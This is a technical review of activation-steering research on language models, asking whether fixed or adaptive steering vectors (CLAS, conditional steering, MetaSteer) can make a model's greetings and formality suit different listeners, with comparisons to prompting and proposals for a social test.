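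They also tried seven types of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type of prompt was clearly better than the others. In Joschka Braun's longer solo follow-up, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the type of prompt. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from how the model represents the behaviour rather than from how the prompts are worded.

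### Does the behaviour have one direction?

Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would be reliable. One is the alignment, mentioned earlier, between the individual differences in activation and their average, which is the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel and make the steering vector shorter, so Braun divided the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way and higher otherwise. It was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least. If the differences are all equally long, a ratio of 2 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector, and a ratio of 4 to 0.25.

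Even the best of these behaviours are therefore far from perfect agreement. Du and colleagues' sentiment direction also fell far short, with a share of the squared length that corresponds to cosines of about 0.41 to 0.55.

The other measurement is how well the two classes separate when one projects their activations onto the steering vector:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

A large d′ means that the examples with and without the behaviour form two tight clusters that are far apart, so one shift can move most of one cluster to the other. Steering was less reliable where the clusters overlapped.

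The greeting example shows how these numbers can hide failures. Suppose a model represents only the title (+1) or first name (−1), and three quarters of the messages go to clients. The appropriate greeting minus the inappropriate one is +2 for each client and −2 for each friend, which averages to +1. The ratio is 2, as good as Braun's most steerable behaviours, and d′ is about 1.15. Yet the vector only promotes titles, so it backfires on every message to a friend, a quarter of the total. A behaviour whose differences all shared one component and otherwise varied at random could have the same ratio with no backfiring. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so a test of a norm should report the cosines and the share of wrong-way effects separately for each relationship. Averages have hidden such splits in practice, as with the self-expression vector that moved Qwen in opposite directions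 in workplace and legal dilemmas.

Agreement is also only comparable between behaviours that share a prompt format. When Braun put an instruction before each training question, the vectors became so consistent that ten pairs of examples gave nearly the same vector as the full set, but steering did not improve. The consistency probably rose because the same instruction adds the same difference to every pair. A norm vector built from prompts that say "be appropriate" and "be inappropriate" could look very coherent for the same reason.

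Braun also reports that trained linear classifiers fully separated the two classes, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence of another case where information can be read from activations but not used for steering, because the classifiers were scored on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on. Each activation in this model has 4,096 entries, and with more entries than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the classes, even if the labels are random.

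The evidence for these predictors is correlational and comes from one model released in 2023, using only questions with two fixed answers. The predictor from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* has wider support. It measures how readable a concept is through the model's output step, and its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. It covers only concepts that a single next word can express, so it suits a choice between "Dr" and "Ngozi" better than the tone of a whole message.

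Ying and colleagues found that steering a model along narrow, domain-specific truth directions made it more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general truth direction, which detects truth across the widest range of contexts, made the model slightly worse at this. If norms are similar, a direction that detects a poor fit in any relationship could work well for monitoring but poorly for steering.

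### Side effects on other behaviour

A vector that reliably produces the intended behaviour can also change others. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of steering a Qwen and a Llama model on bias, harmful output and hallucination, and measured ten behaviours that weren't targeted, including sycophancy, commonsense morality and political views. How well the steering worked depended on the combination of method, model and target, and a poor combination could severely disturb the other behaviours. The paper also cites earlier work in which steering a model's tendency to refuse requests made it less accurate on a test of common misconceptions.

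They did not steer politeness, but they mention that training models to be polite may also make them agree too much. Researchers should run the same check on a politeness vector. If a user asks for comments on a client letter that quotes the wrong price, the steered model can be courteous but should still point out the error.

The layer where a direction is added affects how much it changes unrelated predictions relative to its intended effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* divides the gain in the target word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma 2 2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer the paper's method recommended and 0.094 at the middle layer, a common default.

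Tests on unrelated prompts would miss the side effect that matters most for a norm, though. A vector meant to make messages to clients more formal might leave answers about arithmetic and geography unchanged but still make every message to a friend too formal.

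## Steering methods that adapt to the context

Steering with a fixed vector applies the same direction v at the same strength α to every message, but a greeting to a client may need the opposite correction from a greeting to a friend. Several methods try to adapt the correction to the context by computing part of the intervention from the activation.

### Steering only when a condition holds

The simplest change is to keep the vector fixed and decide for each prompt whether to add it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do this with a second vector, u, which represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests:

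h′ = h + αv if sim(h, u) > θ, otherwise h′ = h

Here sim is the cosine between the activation and its projection onto u, and θ is a threshold. (The rule can also be reversed, so that it applies below the threshold.)

The method was tested on refusals, with 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. The other six models showed the same pattern. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt made the models refuse harmless requests too.

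For greetings, u would separate clients from friends and v would raise formality. A single rule that adds v for clients leaves messages to friends unchanged, so it can't remove a title that a friend would find stiff. Removing it would take a second rule that subtracts v for friends. Lee, Padhi and colleagues combined rules of opposite sign, but found that the rules could interfere with each other and weaken the refusals they were meant to add.

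Social conditions may also be harder to detect than harmful requests. The method restricted a model to one topic more successfully when that topic was very different from the others, such as hate speech, than when it was closer to them, such as legal opinions. A message to a client and a message to a friend may be about the same file, so topic may not distinguish them. The similarity measure could also cause errors because its formula, as written, ignores the sign of the projection. If messages to clients and friends had projections of +1 and −1, the condition would treat them alike. A threshold on the signed projection would avoid this.

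### Letting the strength vary

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, also keep the direction fixed, but compute a new strength for each activation. Their method, CLAS, uses

h′ = h + (s·h + b)v

where s is a "sensing vector" and b a constant, both learned from examples of the desired output. The strength s·h + b can be negative, so the same direction can raise formality in one message and lower it in another.

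Suppose again that the activation holds only the wording f and the listener c. Let v = (1, 0), s = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The strength is then c − f, and the new wording is f + (c − f) = c.

| Planned greeting | f | c | Strength | New f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title, senior client | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 (title) |
| First name, senior client | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 (title) |
| Title, friend | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 (first name) |
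| First name, friend | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 (first name) |

All four greetings end up appropriate, even though no linear probe on f and c can separate appropriate greetings from inappropriate ones. Steering towards the norm is easier here than detecting whether a greeting follows it, because detection requires the product fc, while steering only requires matching the wording to the listener.

The same formula suits norms that are a matter of degree. Suppose a model represented social distance (D), power (P), imposition (R) and the softening already in the wording (F) along separate directions. Steering with strength D + P + R − F would then add whatever softening a message lacked and remove any excess. Steering for a society that gave power twice the weight would require a different sensing vector.

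Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with steering at a fixed strength on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and ornate vocabulary. The prompts did not mention the task. Both methods used the same directions and set the strength using ten examples per task.

| Model | Accuracy, fixed strength | Accuracy, CLAS | Tuning time, fixed strength | Tuning time, CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
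| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 60 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 177 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 65 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 36 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

CLAS is faster than searching for a fixed strength because it learns from finished examples, while the search requires the model to write new answers at every setting. However, those examples take more work to produce than labels.

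The tasks closest to formality benefited least from CLAS, which gained 34 points on arithmetic but only 1.5 on positive sentiment, and lost almost 5 on ornate vocabulary. These style tasks require the same change every time, so a fixed steering strength already suits them.

Another of Hsu and colleagues' experiments is more like the case of the friend and the client. The model had to return two edited versions of a document, followed by an exact copy. Depending on the task, the two versions had to be negative then positive, plain then ornate, or wordy then summarized. Each pair of opposites used a single direction per layer. None of the 40 fixed strengths the researchers tried, some positive and some negative, did well on both versions. CLAS did well on both in all four models, and usually copied the original almost perfectly.

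One direction can push two parts of the same text in opposite ways. But the output format labelled the two versions, and the labels showed where each change belonged. By contrast, a prompt about a client may give only indirect clues to the relationship.

In-distribution steering, by Vogels and colleagues, chooses the strength on a different principle:

α(h) = the largest α for which dist(h + αv) ≤ ε

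The function dist measures how far an activation lies from the activations for prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour, adjusting for how much those activations vary in each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of those activations fall. If no steering strength brings the activation within ε, the method uses the strength that brings it closest.

The researchers scored steering by the share of unaligned answers it corrected, with negative scores when it made good ones worse. In open-ended writing, the adaptive method averaged 0.55 across six models, compared with 0.32 for a fixed strength of 1, though its perplexity was slightly worse (4.7 against 4.3). The adaptive method steered harder on average, at least in Gemma 2 2B, but raising the fixed strength from 1 to 1.5 lowered its score to 0.27, so greater strength alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

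If the target behaviour is formality, this method makes both greetings formal and only pushes less when a message is already formal. It could work for both listeners if the target were appropriate messages, both formal and informal, and v were still the direction for formality. Appropriate messages to the friend use first names, so only a negative α could bring a message that addresses the friend by title back within the limit. Vogels and colleagues did not test such a target.

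### Letting the direction vary

Varying a steering vector's strength isn't enough if the model has already computed fc, which represents whether the greeting fits. With fc as a third entry in the activation, the corrections for the client and the friend are (2, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, 2). These are at right angles, so scaling a single vector can't produce both. One could instead intervene in an earlier layer, before the model computes fc, or let the vector's direction change with the input.

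*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) computes a new steering vector at each layer from the current activation of the final token, using a linear approximation of how the layers transform activations.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, get a varying direction by changing how attention works. They add a small trained matrix to each of the four weight matrices in every attention module:

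W′ = W + ABᵀ

The original weights W stay as they were, and A and B are fixed after training. But attention compares tokens with one another, so the same change in the weights can shift the activations differently in different prompts. Jafari and colleagues write the effect as

h′ ≈ h + α(x, k) d(x, k)

where x is the instruction, k is the concept to steer towards, and both the strength α and the direction d can depend on the two. They trained the matrices once per model, on about 62,000 or 165,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then used them on new concepts. This is closer to fine-tuning than to adding a vector.

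Such a method can in principle produce both (2, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, 2), but the user also has to write the concept into the prompt under its own heading. The 150 concepts in one of the paper's analyses include a formal tone, an informal tone and polite markers such as "please" as separate entries. A user who enters "formal tone" for one message and "informal tone" for the other has already decided what suits each listener. A concept such as "a greeting that suits the reader" would leave that decision to the model, but the paper doesn't report testing one.

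To see how far the method departs from a fixed vector, Jafari and colleagues averaged its displacement over many instructions for each of the 150 concepts. They then took the cosine between this average and the difference-of-means vector v_k for the same concept:

cos(v_k, average over x of d(x, k))

Averaged over six models, agreement was higher for concepts that change a whole answer, such as its language or format, and lower for those concerning how an argument develops. The paper warns that a low cosine shows disagreement only with this particular vector. Another fixed direction might still match, and the cosine doesn't measure how many dimensions the model's representation has.

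A high cosine would also be inconclusive. In the greeting example, the average correction exactly matches the difference-of-means vector for a good fit, although neither individual correction does. The average could therefore look like a fixed vector even when the method makes a different correction for each listener. The displacement also includes the effect of writing the concept into the prompt, so the cosine does not isolate what the trained matrices add.

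### Has the norm moved into the controller?

One objection is that a method that detects the context itself no longer stores the norm in the direction. In the CLAS example, v = (1, 0) represents only titles. Changing the sensing vector from (−1, 1) to (−1, −1) reverses the norm without changing v, because the new wording becomes −c, which gives friends titles and clients first names.

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) made a chatbot character in Qwen3.5-4B warmer or more distant by changing a single neuron, which amounts to adding a fixed vector. A schedule prepared in advance set the sign of the change for each reply. Over 24 planned changes of mood, three language models judged that the replies had moved the intended way 21, 19 and 18 times, compared with 7, 9 and 8 for a random neuron. Most of the effect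 came from the distant replies, since the warm ones scored about the same as unsteered ones, which were already near the warm end of the scale. The neuron controls a social stance, but the schedule alone determines when the character is warm, and it takes no account of what the other person has written.

Hsu and colleagues' tests with random directions also support the objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with learned strengths reached 72.4%, compared with 65.1% for the proper direction with a fixed strength. In the three Llama models, random directions with learned strengths did worse than the proper direction with a fixed strength, but far better than random directions with fixed strengths. Success with CLAS is therefore weak evidence that v represents the intended concept. Using v to detect the concept is a better check. Averaged over layers, the directions for the 11 tasks identified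 their concepts with 93% to 97% accuracy, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions.

The objection is right about where the rule lies, but directions still matter. The CLAS controller is a weighted sum, so it can match the greeting to the listener only if the listener's identity can be read linearly from the activation. It also needs a direction along which the wording changes. A working controller for greetings would therefore support the claims that directions encode a form and a contextual factor, but the rule connecting them would be in s. Someone who only wants suitable messages doesn't need to care where the rule is, as long as it also holds for listeners outside the training examples.

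### Why not just write a prompt?

A prompt can tell the model to use titles with clients and first names with friends, and the model's own layers then apply the rule. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a kind of steering whose strength varies by token, and presents an intervention trained to reproduce the activations that a prompt creates. On this view, adaptive steering and prompting may change a model in similar ways, but anyone can read and edit the prompt.

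In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, steering clearly beat prompting only where the model resisted the instruction or applied it unreliably. On the two tasks about refusing or answering harmful requests, CLAS scored 88% and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 13% and 68% for a prompt that described the task. On the other nine tasks, the prompt averaged 88.9% and CLAS 85.1%. In the smallest Llama, the prompt averaged 56.8% on those nine and CLAS 55.2%. Lee, Padhi and colleagues also found that conditional steering beat prompting in most categories, but their task was also refusal.

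MetaSteer outperformed prompting on a benchmark that gives each answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for expressing a concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Its advantage ranged from 0.06 in Qwen3-4B to 0.65 in Llama-3.2-3B. However, its training data came from the same family of concept datasets as the benchmark, and in five of the six models its answers followed the instruction less closely than prompted answers. Since MetaSteer also puts the concept in the prompt, the most informative control would be the same prompt without the trained matrices.

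A prompt is therefore the sensible first choice for greetings. Steering might still help where models have learned the rule but apply it inconsistently. In Jeong and colleagues' Korean tests, for example, models often mixed two speech levels even though the prompt named the right one. A controller could in principle correct each verb ending as the model generates it.

### What a social test would need

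None of these studies tests whether an adaptive method adjusts politeness to the listener. The nearest evidence for MetaSteer comes from games and social scenarios, neither of which measures whether a message suits its reader. Jafari and colleagues steered models towards emotions such as anger in two games about dividing money, and checked whether offers and acceptances shifted as people's do. The scores were 15 to 22 out of 30, where shifts in random directions would average 15. In branching social scenarios, steering towards a trait such as prosociality raised the main score by about four to six points in five of six models.

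Studies that measure polite wording have not made the steering depend on the listener. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) steered agents in negotiations and found consistent changes in how often the buyer expressed thanks, apologised or made indirect requests, but no significant change in prices or in how often the two sides agreed. The study counted apologies whether or not the other side would find them excessive. Kialy and colleagues made text more or less formal in nine languages, but they set the steering strength by hand.

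A suitable measure would have to separate how formal a message is from how formal it should be. *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)* (2026) proposes one for Polish, with e-mails as its example. It estimates observed and expected formality independently, then compares them, allowing a range of deviation. The implementation is preliminary and still needs validation. To evaluate steering, such an index could score the same request written to the friend and to the client, with native speakers setting the permitted range for each. A steering method would pass only if both messages fell within their ranges, and if this also held for relationships that its controller had not seen in training.
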